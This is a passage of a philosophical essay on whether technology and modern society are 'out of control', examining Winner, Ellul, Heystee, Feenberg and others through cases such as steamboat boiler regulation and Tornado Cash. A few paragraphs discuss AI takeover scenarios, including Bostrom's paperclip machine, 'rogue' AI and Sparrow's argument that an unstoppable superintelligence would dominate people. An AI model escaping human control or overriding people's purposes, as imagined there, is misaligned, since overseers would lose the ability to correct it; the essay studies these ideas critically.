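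Now suppose that the thermostat works, and she keeps it at 20 only because of the advertisements. On Dennett's definition she controls the temperature, but the manufacturer has in effect chosen it by influencing what she wants. Neither asking her whether she is satisfied nor testing the dial will reveal this.

Winner accepts that such wants are real, but argues that they are not autonomous, because the organisation that satisfies them also produced them. He considers the objection that people's wants always depend on what their society can make. Soap, for example, came to seem a necessity only after factories began to produce it. He replies that companies now create wants much more deliberately than anyone did in the past.

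Whether a want was created deliberately is a doubtful test, however. Soap manufacturers also advertised heavily, and most people who learn this will keep washing because soap prevents disease. It may be better to ask whether people would keep a want after learning how they acquired it. Even then, the same advertisements and schools may have shaped the standards they use to judge it. Anyone who uses human purposes to define when a system is out of control has to specify whether purposes shaped this way count.

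### When nobody can be found who decides

In Winner's account, the managers of these networks can shape what everyone else wants without being in control. Karl Marx, by contrast, argued that the machinery of a factory dominated its workers, but that behind the machinery stood an owner who profited from it. Winner replies that later theorists, including Ellul, had good reason to doubt that anyone needed to be behind the machinery. The wealth and power of a ruling class show only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride", not that it directs the system.

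One of Winner's examples is a badly built supertanker that breaks up and spills oil on a beach. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and engineers decided how to design them. But the accident also depends on decades of other developments, including growing demand for oil and the rules under which ships sail. Nobody decided on this whole set of circumstances, and the people who live near the beach were never asked about it.

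Complexity makes it even harder to find someone responsible. Winner observed that specialists each understand a small part of a network and have to take the rest on trust. Computers then hide many of the connections that clerks used to handle in person, as in banking and travel reservations. A clerk may be able to read out a customer's incorrect bill but not explain or change it. Winner wrote that every bureaucrat and expert he had met complained of having no real power. People who grow up with such a network may see it simply as the world, not as something that anyone made. *Technological Determinism*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, puts this at the centre of Winner's idea of lost agency.

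Claims of powerlessness can be self-serving. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed the Nazi regime's crimes partly on runaway technology. Winner rejects this excuse. If he accepted it, his theory would be open to Joseph Pitt's charge that blaming technology lets people escape responsibility. Speer had choices that would have made a difference, while a clerk in his ministry had far fewer, though probably some.

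People may also be able to change a situation that nobody chose. After tanker accidents, governments agreed on rules about liability, pollution and, eventually, double hulls. According to the International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 2 a year in the 2010s. The rules were probably not the only cause, and the world went on using oil, but people did regain a good deal of control.

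### Can people take control back?

Ellul often wrote as if technique had a life of its own. Winner thought such language filled a gap in people's understanding, much as the word "soul" might for someone who cannot yet explain human behaviour. In his view, technology seems to have a purpose because nobody can follow all its connections. As Son reads him, technology is only "semiautonomous", and people let it get out of control by ignoring its political side. They treated machines as neutral tools, so they argued about good and bad uses after engineers had settled the most important questions. Winner compares this to asking who is at bat when the baseball game is over.

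People who gave up control through neglect cannot always get it back by paying attention, just as someone who ignores a small fire cannot put it out an hour later by noticing it. Winner's own theory makes the problem worse, because he says that whoever is in power will be forced to take roughly the same steps to maintain large networks. One of his examples is the Russian Revolution. Lenin thought that capitalist technology had made administration so simple that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take part in it. The revolutionaries kept the technology, but the specialists and the hierarchy stayed too.

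The best way to reconcile these claims is to say that the Bolsheviks changed who owned the machines but not the machines themselves. Winner held that modern technology is badly made, not merely misused, so his remedies address its design. Ellul expected a centralised state to coordinate every technique, but Winner expected large organisations to resist central control, so no single authority could impose the redesign by order.

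Winner proposed that people treat technology as a form of legislation. A law binds people who never voted for it, and a road network likewise determines who can get to work without a car. Son quotes Winner's statement that technology shapes "the basic pattern and content of human activity in our time". If this is right, the public should debate the design of a road network as it debates a bill, and should also debate old technologies that everyone takes for granted. According to Son, Winner also wanted new kinds of technology that are more flexible and allow more public participation.

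Some communities already do something like this. Many Old Order Amish congregations in North America decide together which devices their members may own, and some allow a telephone in a shared hut but not in the house, where it might interrupt family life. However, these are small groups whose members largely agree on how they want to live, and a country has no such agreement. A country also faces a problem of timing that the British writer David Collingridge described in 1980: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they find out, it is hard to change.

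Flexible technology would help with this, because people could correct mistakes later. But sometimes a network is useful because it is hard to change. A city can move a bus route overnight, while a tram line is likely to stay for decades, so builders have a reason to put homes and shops beside it.

Winner's other remedy was to take systems apart to learn what depends on them. He called it Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, but he did not propose destroying machines. A group would agree to do without some technology for a time and observe what stopped working and what its members missed. This is the more promising answer to reverse adaptation, because it gives people something to compare their present wants with.

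Stockholm ran a mild version of this experiment in 2006, when it charged drivers to enter and leave the inner city for seven months. Traffic at the boundary fell by about a fifth, so many of the journeys were less necessary than they had seemed. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority of the city's voters later chose to keep it. The vote doesn't show whether they had discovered what they really wanted or had adapted to the charge, as they had earlier adapted to free roads.

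The method has other limits. No government could switch off a country's electricity for a month to see what happened, because hospital patients would die. Short trials can also mislead. A month without cars would show how badly a city built for them copes, but not how the city would work once shops had moved back within walking distance, which would take years.

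## Heystee's definition and the condition of re-subordination

Winner thought people might take back some control over technology, while Ellul mostly wrote as if that control were gone. B.W.D. Heystee's *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (2023) sides with Ellul and gives an explicit definition that readers can use to check the claim. A thing is out of control if what it does goes against "human interests and/or purposes" and it has "no obvious possibility of being (re-)subordinated" to them.

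The definition sets two conditions. The conflict condition is that the system conflicts with what people want or need. The no-remedy condition is that there is no obvious way to bring it into line with those wants or needs. A lift that keeps stopping at the wrong floor meets the conflict condition, but it is not out of control if a mechanic can repair it that afternoon.

A system can serve people's purposes while harming their interests, as a cigarette factory does when it keeps smokers supplied. Heystee's definition joins the two with "and/or", so conflict with either is enough, and almost every large system conflicts with something that somebody wants. Heystee applies the definition to the whole of modern society but does not say how much conflict is required or how many people's interests or purposes must be involved. If any conflict counts, every society has always met the conflict condition.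 The claim is therefore interesting only if it means that modern society runs counter to the purposes of most people who live in it, on matters they care about.

Heystee responds to warnings that artificial intelligence will get out of control in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagines a machine with the goal of making paperclips that turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, also fears a future loss of control. Heystee defers to them on how likely such disasters are, but objects that their warnings encourage people to believe they are in control now.

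### The argument that society already qualifies

Heystee does not number the steps of the argument, but they are roughly these:

1. A system is out of control if it runs counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious possibility of subordinating it to them.
2. People in modern society organise it for maximum efficiency.
3. A society that people organise for maximum efficiency does not pursue human ends.
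4. People's ability to limit or direct technical development is marginal at best, so there is no obvious possibility of subordinating modern society to human ends.
5. Therefore, modern society is out of control.

Premises 2 to 4 rest on Ellul's six characteristics of technique, so the doubts about those characteristics also apply to the premises. For example, Heystee supports premise 4 partly with Ellul's mistaken claim that the atomic bomb had to be developed before nuclear power.

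The conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. Premise 3 is only that society does not aim at human ends, whereas the conflict condition is met only if society works against them. A chain of bakeries may be run only for profit, but its customers still get bread. Adam Smith made the same point in 1776 about the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who supply our dinner out of regard for their own interest.

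The gap remains because pursuing efficiency doesn't always work against human purposes. In late 1966, health workers fighting smallpox in eastern Nigeria were short of vaccine, so they vaccinated the people around each outbreak instead of everyone. This used far fewer doses and stopped the disease. Other countries adopted the method, and the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

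Heystee's summary of Ellul offers a more modest premise, that technique diminishes or excludes whatever human ends might disturb its efficiency. Elsewhere in the paper, Heystee tries to avoid writing about technique as if it acted by itself, so it is better to say that when managers and officials organise society for efficiency, they shut out the human ends that would get in the way, including some important ones. If that is true, society does run counter to some important purposes, and the argument is valid.

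Whether this is true is a factual question that the paper's evidence does not settle. Heystee says that the drive for efficiency has reduced the part people play in factories, cockpits and statistical offices. But an activity can serve people's ends better even when they play a smaller part in it. Airline pilots do much less of the flying than they did in 1950, and passengers are much safer. Some pilots may miss flying by hand, and that loss has to be weighed against the passengers' gain.

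Some of Ellul's examples come closer to conflict. He thought technical progress once had clear aims, such as comfort and hygiene, but now often required people to sacrifice them. He pointed to the scientists living in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were dangerous, and to would-be astronauts in uncomfortable training camps. But these groups were small, and most of their members put up with the discomfort for something they wanted, such as defeating Germany or going into space.

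Sunday closing in Germany is evidence against the premise, because most shops close even though using the buildings every day would be more efficient. The constitution has protected Sunday rest since 1919, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court strengthened the protection by striking down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. Heystee, following Ellul, would call this a vestige of an older civilisation, which technique has not yet erased because bigger obstacles come first. That answer makes the premise very hard to refute, because the end of Sunday closing would support it, while another century of Sunday closing could be explained as a delay.

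Heystee's definition requires conflict, but Heystee later calls technological society out of control merely because it is not subordinate to human purposes, which makes the gap between the two conditions easy to miss. Elsewhere, Heystee uses "out of control" to mean that technique is autonomous. If a lack of subordination were enough, the argument would need no extra premise about conflict, but "out of control" would also describe systems that only benefit people.

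### A system that works well and that nobody can change

Crossing the two conditions gives four combinations:

| | Serves people's purposes | Runs counter to people's purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **There is an obvious remedy** | A heated room with a working thermostat | Badly timed traffic lights that an engineer can reset |
| **There is no obvious remedy** | A useful satellite that nobody can steer | A car skidding on ice |

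Under Heystee's definition, only the skidding car is out of control. The looser wording later in the paper would arguably include the satellite too. The satellite is a real one, LAGEOS, a metal ball about 60 centimetres across that NASA launched in 1976. It is covered in reflectors and has no engine or electronics. Scientists bounce laser beams off it to measure how continents move. Nobody can change its orbit, and it will probably stay up for millions of years.

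It would be odd to call LAGEOS out of control, even though nobody controls its path, just as nobody controls the moon's. When people have no control over a thing and no complaint about it, it is neither under control nor out of control. The stated definition allows for this middle position, which is a good reason to prefer it to the looser wording.

The householder whose thermostat is jammed at 20 degrees, the temperature she wants, is a more awkward case. Suppose she catches flu one evening and wants 24. By Heystee's definition the heating goes out of control at that point, though it is working exactly as it did that morning. This can be defended, since a child's coat can also become too small without changing. But it makes the definition a poor warning, because the householder could not have adjusted the heating before she fell ill either, and it would have been better to find that out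 while she was well.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, has a different worry about systems that serve people well. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that person never uses it. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree in this sense under a superintelligent AI, even one that treated them kindly. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once said that, if we were lucky, such machines might keep us as pets, and Sparrow replies that pets are still pets even when their owners are kind.

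Sparrow's argument explains why a kind but unstoppable AI is more troubling than LAGEOS, which cannot interfere with anyone's choices. Some people will find the standard too strict, because a loving and all-powerful god would also fail it. Even those who accept it have a reason to fear such an AI, but not to say that it is already out of control. It would be clearer to call the AI uncontrollable and keep "out of control" for systems that also run counter to what people want. People could then object to building it without claiming that it had gone wrong.

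A system may belong in different cells for different people. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments so that outsiders cannot trace them. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically. In a case brought by six users, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024) described the code as "unownable, uncontrollable, and unchangeable—even by its creators". The service belongs with LAGEOS for someone who wants to donate privately, but the US Treasury would put it with the skidding car. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), a law firm's note on the case, the Treasury had sanctioned the service for allegedly helping criminals, including some linked to North Korea, to launder money. The court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because code that nobody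 can own is not property under the relevant law.

The answer also depends on whether "the system" means the program or the network of people who used it. Nobody could rewrite the program's contracts, but the network was still within human control. Use of the service fell sharply after the Treasury imposed the sanctions in August 2022, because many of the companies and websites around the code obeyed them.

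### Obvious to whom?

The no-remedy condition would be much harder to meet if it required "no possibility" instead of "no obvious possibility". A remedy can exist without anyone knowing about it, as with the burglar at the safe, and Heystee does not say who has to find it obvious.

In April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers lowered a steel dome over the leak, but ice-like crystals clogged it. Pumping heavy mud into the well also failed. A tight cap stopped the oil on 15 July, after 87 days. People on the Louisiana coast who followed these attempts on television could see no obvious remedy. The engineers knew early on that a relief well, drilled to meet the damaged one deep underground, would probably work but would take months. Whether the well was out of control in May therefore depends on whose knowledge counts and on how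 long a remedy may take.

The lack of an off switch does not show that a whole society cannot change its attitude to efficiency. Heystee argues, correctly, that technique is everywhere and nowhere, so there is no machine to switch off and no software to reprogram. But people have changed many things that have no switch. Nearly half of British adults smoked in 1974, and about one in eight did fifty years later. Taxes, advertising bans, medical advice and changing manners all contributed, and nobody in 1974 could have named a single measure that would achieve this. Changing a society's attitude to efficiency would be far harder than reducing smoking.

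Heystee's definition also distinguishes between not knowing that a problem exists and not knowing how to fix it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory did not see the problem, but the remedy was obvious, so by this definition the factory was never out of control. It would have been if he had seen the unsold bottles piling up but had not known how to stop the line, even though his ignorance bankrupts him in both cases.

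A more usable condition would depend on whether the people whose control is in question know of something they could do that would probably work within a stated time. By that standard, the Deepwater Horizon well was out of the engineers' control if the goal was to save that summer's fishing, but not if the goal was to seal the well eventually.

### Did anyone have control before?

The brackets in "(re-)subordinated" leave open whether people must have had control before. Heystee thinks they did, following Ellul's account of older techniques, and traces the change to five developments that coincided around the end of the eighteenth century, among them a growing population and long technical experience. If this is right, people would be regaining control they once had.

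Most people probably never had control over technology. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans, in England, made the townspeople pay to grind their grain at his watermills. He confiscated their hand mills and paved a floor of the abbey with the millstones, which rebels tore up in 1381. The watermills were subordinate to the abbot's purposes, not the townspeople's. A modern warehouse is subordinate to its owner's purposes in the same way, so if the medieval mill counts as under human control, the warehouse probably does too.

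The American engineer Edward Lee makes a more general objection. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he writes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's deliberate decision. Lee held this belief for most of his 40 years of writing software. He now thinks that the programming languages and other tools engineers inherit shape what they make more than their decisions do, and that the surrounding culture has at least as much influence on which products survive. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, for whom the sea in a sense designed the fishing boats of Brittany, because builders copied the boats that came back and the bad ones sank before anybody could copy them.

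Lee's objection counts against the phrase "losing control", but a thing can be out of control without anybody having lost control of it. Firefighters call a forest fire started by lightning out of control until they contain it, although nobody had control of it to begin with. Heystee's definition covers such a fire because of the brackets, so Lee's argument counts only against the history that goes with the definition.

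The boats are also relevant to the conflict condition. Nobody directed their development, yet it served the fishermen well, because the sea eliminated the boats that would have drowned them. Lee thinks that digital technologies succeed by spreading, and a product may spread widely without doing its users any good. So whether an undirected process serves people depends on what determines which designs survive. This suggests that Heystee could better close the gap in the argument by showing that modern society selects its methods by a standard that no longer matches what people want. That would take evidence about particular industries, which the paper does not offer.

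Lee says that people can nudge technology with incentives, penalties and public education, just as gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If so, technology does not meet Heystee's no-remedy condition, even though Lee thinks nobody has ever controlled it. Lee gives little evidence that nudging works, and his main example is a failure. He argues that privacy laws have done little because users give up their privacy even when companies tell them what will happen to their data. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) repeats the pessimistic half of the argument, that bad outcomes could follow even if every engineer made ethical decisions.

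Lee also finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. That is right if taken literally, but billions of people can act through a few institutions, as they did when their governments agreed to stop making the gases that destroy ozone.

### Why "out of control" and not "rogue"

The Center for AI Safety and similar groups speak of "rogue" AI. Heystee avoids calling technique rogue because the word implies an enemy. The paperclip machine would be rogue, since it would take apart things that people consciously want to keep. Technique, by contrast, meets little resistance. Schools and universities train accountants, doctors and factory workers to do their jobs efficiently, and most of them come to see efficiency as good because it seems to help them pursue their own ends. They also learn to prefer ends that fit an efficient life. The few who choose an inefficient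 life end up on the margins, where they disturb nobody. Heystee concludes that technique is "superordinate" to human ends because it shapes them.

This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, and it creates a difficulty for the definition. If people have come to want what technological society gives them, it is hard to see how that society runs counter to their purposes. Ellul wrote that ends seem to disappear because the means have become so great. This makes the difficulty worse, since technological society cannot run counter to ends that nobody has.

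Heystee avoids this problem by counting only purposes that people have freely chosen. Suppose an accountant learned at school to value speed, enjoys clearing her desk by five and spends her bonus on a faster phone. Society serves her purposes, but Heystee would say that she did not choose them freely, so her contentment does not show that the system is under human control.

For this reply to work, "freely" needs a meaning that some purposes satisfy and others don't. It cannot mean "without influence", because a monk's love of silence owes as much to his monastery as the accountant's love of speed owes to her school. It might mean that a person knew of real alternatives and could have taken them, but that is hard to judge even in cases people have considered carefully. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which spared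 the children much of the training that Heystee blames for producing compliant workers. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, pointed out that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. It isn't clear whether the Amish child or the future accountant chooses more freely.

If the standard is so strict that nobody's purposes pass, society has no free purposes to conflict with, and the conflict condition can never hold. If it is lenient, the accountant's purposes pass, and much of the conflict disappears. A standard in between might support Heystee, but only with evidence about what people would want if they were under less pressure. Swedish lottery winners provide a little of that evidence. Most of them keep working after a large win and reduce their hours only slightly. Perhaps they freely want to work, or perhaps they were trained to want it and still do after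 they no longer need the money.

The Canadian philosopher George Grant, who learned much from Ellul, would have rejected testing purposes by how freely people chose them. Heystee (2023) explains why in *The Unlovable Violence of Technique*. Grant thought that a technological society encourages people to regard good and bad as "values", preferences that they impose on a world of neutral facts. People who think this way come to see freedom as the essence of being human, and they then need ever more technology to overcome natural obstacles to what they choose. On this view, the demand for freely chosen purposes comes from technological society, so Heystee's reply judges that society by one of its own standards.

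Grant had another standard. He believed, with Plato, that people discover what is good rather than choose it. On this view, Heystee could base the conflict condition on interests rather than purposes, since a society might satisfy everyone's wishes and still keep them from living well. Grant's main evidence was the Vietnam War. He thought that technological society treats people as objects to manage and has no reason to avoid violence when violence is the most efficient method, so he saw the war as characteristic of that society, not as a lapse. The example is weaker than he supposed, because Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC without modern technique, and the American bombing of Vietnam was hardly efficient, since it did not win the war.

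Appealing to real interests avoids the problem of shaped preferences, but someone then has to say what those interests are. This is easy in some cases, such as smokers' interest in healthy lungs. It is much harder to tell the contented accountant that her life is going badly when neither she nor her doctor can find anything wrong with it.

### If enough people resist

In a footnote, Heystee repeats the concession in Ellul's foreword that enough people taking a stand could change the direction of society, in a way that nobody can foresee. This means people could bring society back under human purposes, so the no-remedy condition now depends on the word "obvious". But the possibility is not hidden, since both Ellul and Heystee describe it in print.

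The condition can still be defended because nobody can foresee the result of resisting technique. In the autumn of 1989, East Germans marched in Leipzig and other cities until their government gave way. Many organisers of the early protests wanted a reformed East Germany that would remain a separate, socialist country. Within a year the country had ceased to exist. The marchers changed its direction but could not choose the new one. If resistance to technique would be like this, people can disturb technological society but have no dependable way of making it serve their purposes. This is probably the most defensible form of the no-remedy condition, though it is much weaker than Heystee's claim elsewhere in the paper that technique "leaves no opportunity for meaningful human intervention".

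The weaker condition also implies less about any particular technology. The New Atlantis presents Ellul as holding that the technical complex as a whole has outgrown human control, even if people can govern individual technologies. AI is an individual technology, or a family of them, so people might be able to govern it even in a society they could not redirect as a whole. Heystee's prediction that calls to pause AI research will have no effect depends on the further claim that nobody can separate one technique from the rest.

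Ellul and Grant disagreed about whether people can stand outside technique. Ellul's view makes it easier to defend Heystee's condition that society runs counter to people's free purposes, and Grant's makes it easier to defend the condition that there is no remedy. Ellul thought people can stand outside technique, so they can have free purposes, but they may also act on them, and then there may be a remedy. Grant thought resistance was practically hopeless, but he also thought the ideal of free choice was part of technique, which leaves no freely chosen purposes outside it for society to run counter to.

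Both conditions could still hold if people had purposes of their own but could not act on them together. Many East Germans were in that position in 1988. They disliked how they lived, but each saw neighbours who seemed to accept it. A year later they could see one another in the streets, which removed this obstacle to acting together.

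## Steamboat boilers and the meaning of efficiency

Heystee takes as a premise that a society organised for maximum efficiency does not pursue human ends. Efficiency is also central to Ellul's definition of technique. If optimising for efficiency were enough to put a system out of human control, anyone could identify such a system by looking at what its managers try to maximise. American steamboats of the early nineteenth century are a good test, because their owners tried hard to carry more for less money and their boilers often exploded.

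The system here was a network of boats, owners, crews, boilermakers, shippers, passengers and, later, government inspectors. The purpose in question was to get passengers and crews to their destinations alive. Each owner had some control over his own boat, but only Congress could make rules for the whole network.

### From the first inquiry to a law that worked

Steamboats carried much of the traffic in the United States, which had long rivers and few paved roads. In June 1816 a boiler on the *Washington* exploded during the boat's trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls this the first deadly boiler explosion on a steamboat. In his essay *Democratic Rationalization*, reworked in *Questioning Technology* (1999), the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg begins the story with that year's accidents. After those accidents, Philadelphia consulted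 experts about safer boilers, but Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852.

Most explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept making steam while passengers and freight came aboard, because building it up again would have wasted time. The water level sank, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that water no longer covered. An 1832 bill would have forbidden crews to keep making steam during stops without an adequate water supply, but it failed.

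Hardly anyone on the rivers understood this process. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why, and some had served apprenticeships of only three months. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people, and the House of Representatives told the Treasury secretary to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Its team spent five years on them and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. The institute published the results in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies, so few boatmen learned of the findings.

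Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted regulation, and many congressmen were reluctant to interfere with private property. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student's paper, treats doubts about property rights and Congress's power over commerce as the most serious obstacle. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and that year Congress passed its first law regulating steamboats.

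The law of 1838 was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no standard to apply. Their only income from the job was the $5 that the owner paid for each visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also required courts to presume that an owner had been negligent if his boiler exploded. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

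The law of 1852 created an inspection service funded by the federal government. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering, and a way to keep the boilers supplied with water. Manufacturers had to use iron plates stamped according to quality, and engineers and pilots could be required to hold licences. By then, owners on the east coast tended to oppose the law, while those on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, wanted the government to take over inspections and pay for them.

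### Counting the dead

Feenberg says that steamboat accidents killed 5,000 people between 1816 and 1852, which is probably too high for boiler explosions. Langlois and colleagues cite the historian Louis Hunter's estimate of 3,270 deaths nationwide up to 1848, and their own figures imply about 770 more on the western rivers in the next four years, for a total of about 4,000, not counting eastern deaths after 1848. *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a book about the 1838 law, puts the number at over 2,000 by 1838, which fits the lower total better. But many of the early counts come from newspapers and could have missed people.

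The larger disagreement is about whether steamboat travel was becoming safer. Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles people travelled on the western rivers each year, and found that the risk of dying in an explosion fell per mile long before 1852. They conclude that this was not "a system out of control". But their figures imply that explosion deaths rose from an average of 54 a year in 1831–36 to 176 a year in 1847–52, because travel grew more than fivefold while the risk per mile fell by about 40 percent. A passenger deciding whether to board would care about the risk per mile, and a congressman might reasonably care more about the yearly total. Whether the network was becoming safer therefore depends on whether one counts deaths per mile or per year.

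The 1852 law almost certainly helped. In a statistical analysis of 1825 to 1860, Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from the 1838 law but found a sharp fall in explosions after the 1852 law. Their figures imply about 1,190 deaths on the western rivers in the eight years up to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although people travelled over 70 percent more miles. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 130 explosions in those later years instead of the 47 that occurred.

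Other changes may account for part of the difference. Around 1850, many owners fitted a "doctor pump", which could feed water to the boilers while the boat was docked, and better gauges came into use. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, this time in 10,000 copies. However, Langlois and colleagues tested for a similar drop beginning in 1848 or 1850 and did not find one, though their study is a first draft.

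This complicates the lesson Feenberg draws. He argues that if technical considerations had determined boiler design, safe boilers would hardly have needed legislation. Some of the improvement came without legislation, as mechanics made better parts and owners bought them. But it came slowly, and legislation seems to have brought the rest forward by several years.

### What the ratio leaves open

An engineer can measure how much of a fire's heat an engine turns into useful work, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But an owner can't choose an engine from that measurement alone. Western steamboats used simple high-pressure engines that were crude by eastern standards but suited rivers where fuel was plentiful and money and skilled mechanics were scarce.

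The efficiency that matters to a buyer is valued output divided by valued input. Suppose a buyer can choose between two boilers that each move 1,200 ton-miles of freight on a typical trip (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). Boiler A costs $10 a trip to buy, fuel and maintain, while boiler B has thicker walls and costs $12.

We can now add the expected harm, which is the probability of an explosion multiplied by the damage it would do. If an explosion would do $5,000 of damage and A explodes once in 1,000 trips, A's expected harm is $5 a trip. If B explodes once in 10,000 trips, its expected harm is $0.50 a trip.

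| | Boiler A | Boiler B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the owner per trip | $10 | $12 |
| Ton-miles per dollar, counting only the owner's costs | 120 | 100 |
| Expected harm per trip | $5 | $0.50 |
| Ton-miles per dollar, counting the harm as well | 80 | 96 |

Boiler A is more efficient by the first measure and boiler B by the second. The ranking changes only because the two measures count different costs.

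The comparison depends on how much value people assign to the harm, as well as on whether they include it. If they valued the damage from an explosion at about $2,222 instead of $5,000, both boilers would cost $12.22 a trip. If they valued it at less than that, boiler A would be cheaper even with the deaths included in the calculation.

An owner could choose A without miscalculating, because he paid the $10 while passengers and crew bore most of the other $5. The law of 1838 made it easier to sue, which was in effect an attempt to make owners pay that $5, but it failed because so few people sued. The law of 1852 instead made boilers like A illegal and left owners free to choose the cheapest of those that passed the test. They could go on maximising ton-miles per dollar as before, but with fewer boilers to choose from.

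Feenberg calls rules of this kind a "technical code". A code expresses a social decision in technical terms, such as the thickness of a wall, and engineers then treat it as part of what a boiler is. He writes that breaking it to save money is "a crime, not a trade-off", and that raising the standard changes the definition of the object and is not a price people pay for safety. The second claim goes too far, because boiler B still costs $2 more than A and somebody pays it, even if nobody remembers the cheaper boiler after twenty years.

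Feenberg's claim that better designs can remove a trade-off is better supported. The doctor pump did this at the docks. Before it, a crew had to choose between keeping up steam to save time and letting the fire die down to save water. The pump let them keep up steam with much less danger.

### Roden on the two halves of Ellul's theory

If efficiency depends on what people count, it is odd to treat it as the essence of technique. The philosopher David Roden argues, in *In and Out of Control*, that two parts of Ellul's theory conflict. The first holds that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency, and the second describes the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous. Roden thinks the second part requires techniques that people can repeat in different contexts, and that this requirement is incompatible with the first part.

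The western steamboat engine suggests why. Suppose a builder copied it for a river where fuel was expensive and good mechanics were easy to find. He would have the same design, and his crew could use the same skills to run it, but the engine would no longer be an efficient choice. According to Ellul, techniques spread from country to country and combine with one another, so a technique must be able to remain the same technique after a move like this one. If so, efficiency cannot be what defines it.

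Roden replaces the essence with an account of copying. He borrows the idea of iterability from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that people can repeat a piece of writing in settings its author never imagined, so no single setting fixes its meaning. A technique can likewise move into new settings if there is a particular mechanism for copying it, which on a steamboat might be a drawing or an apprenticeship. Roden thinks this version of Ellul's theory is plausible and makes only modest assumptions. It allows techniques to multiply by a process that nobody can control, but he finds no reason to think the process prescribes any particular set of values.

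Another of Feenberg's examples fits this conclusion. The French telephone company created a network called Teletel to give its subscribers access to databases, and designed a home terminal for it, the Minitel. Many subscribers used the terminal mainly to chat anonymously with strangers, in search of company or sex. The spread of the terminals did not determine what people would value them for. The example supports only half of Roden's view, since the company could have shut the network down.

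If Roden is right, a society might keep its own ends even if it can't control how its techniques multiply. By Heystee's definition, such a society would be out of control only if the techniques that happened to spread also ran counter to people's interests or purposes. This is not very reassuring, because the process prescribes no values and so does nothing to protect the ones people have.

Ellul could try to resolve the conflict by defining technique as the search for the most efficient method, rather than any particular method. Western and eastern builders would then have practised the same technique even though they built different engines, because both looked for what worked best on their own waters. This probably makes the theory consistent, but nobody can search for the most efficient boiler before deciding whether scalding deckhands counts against a boiler's efficiency.

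### Feenberg on designs that work equally well

Feenberg's chapter *The Limits of Technical Rationality*, also from the 1999 book, starts from this gap. He points out that people have to decide the type and quality of a process's output before they can measure its efficiency. He adds that several designs will usually work, and that technical principles alone seldom determine which one to choose. So the interests and beliefs of the groups who influence the design settle the choice that efficiency leaves open.

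Feenberg takes his main illustration from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the late nineteenth century there were two kinds of bicycle. One had a very large front wheel, which made it fast but unstable, and young men raced it. The other, the "safety", had two low wheels of equal size and appealed to people who wanted to get to the shops. Asking which was more efficient would have been pointless without saying at what. The safety won, and later inventors improved it, so the high-wheeler now looks like a clumsy first attempt. Feenberg says it was a different machine for a different purpose.

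The end of the bicycle story fits Feenberg's argument less well. Once John Dunlop's air-filled tyres came into use, around 1890, the safety bicycle was faster than the high-wheeler as well as safer, and racers switched to it too. When one design is better by every measure anyone cares about, society has little left to decide. Feenberg's argument applies to choices like the one between boilers A and B, where people must give up some of one good to get more of another.

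Boilers also differ from bicycles in that people hardly disagreed about what a boiler was for, and no one wanted an explosion. They disagreed about whether owners should pay to prevent explosions when others would suffer most of the harm. Because one side owned the boats, "social choice" is a mild term for this conflict.

It is unclear what the public chose. Feenberg reports that people kept travelling by steamboat in growing numbers, which the owners took as a vote of confidence, but politicians also won votes by demanding safety. Some people must have both bought tickets and voted for those politicians. Feenberg says that either the market or politics could have decided the matter, and that the boilers would have differed accordingly. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, a critique of his work, objects that he has no way to tell when a public challenge to a design advances democratic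 ideals and when it doesn't. That is a serious gap in a theory of democracy, but it matters less for the question of control, because control requires only that people could have brought about a different result, good or bad.

### Why the choice may be open only on paper

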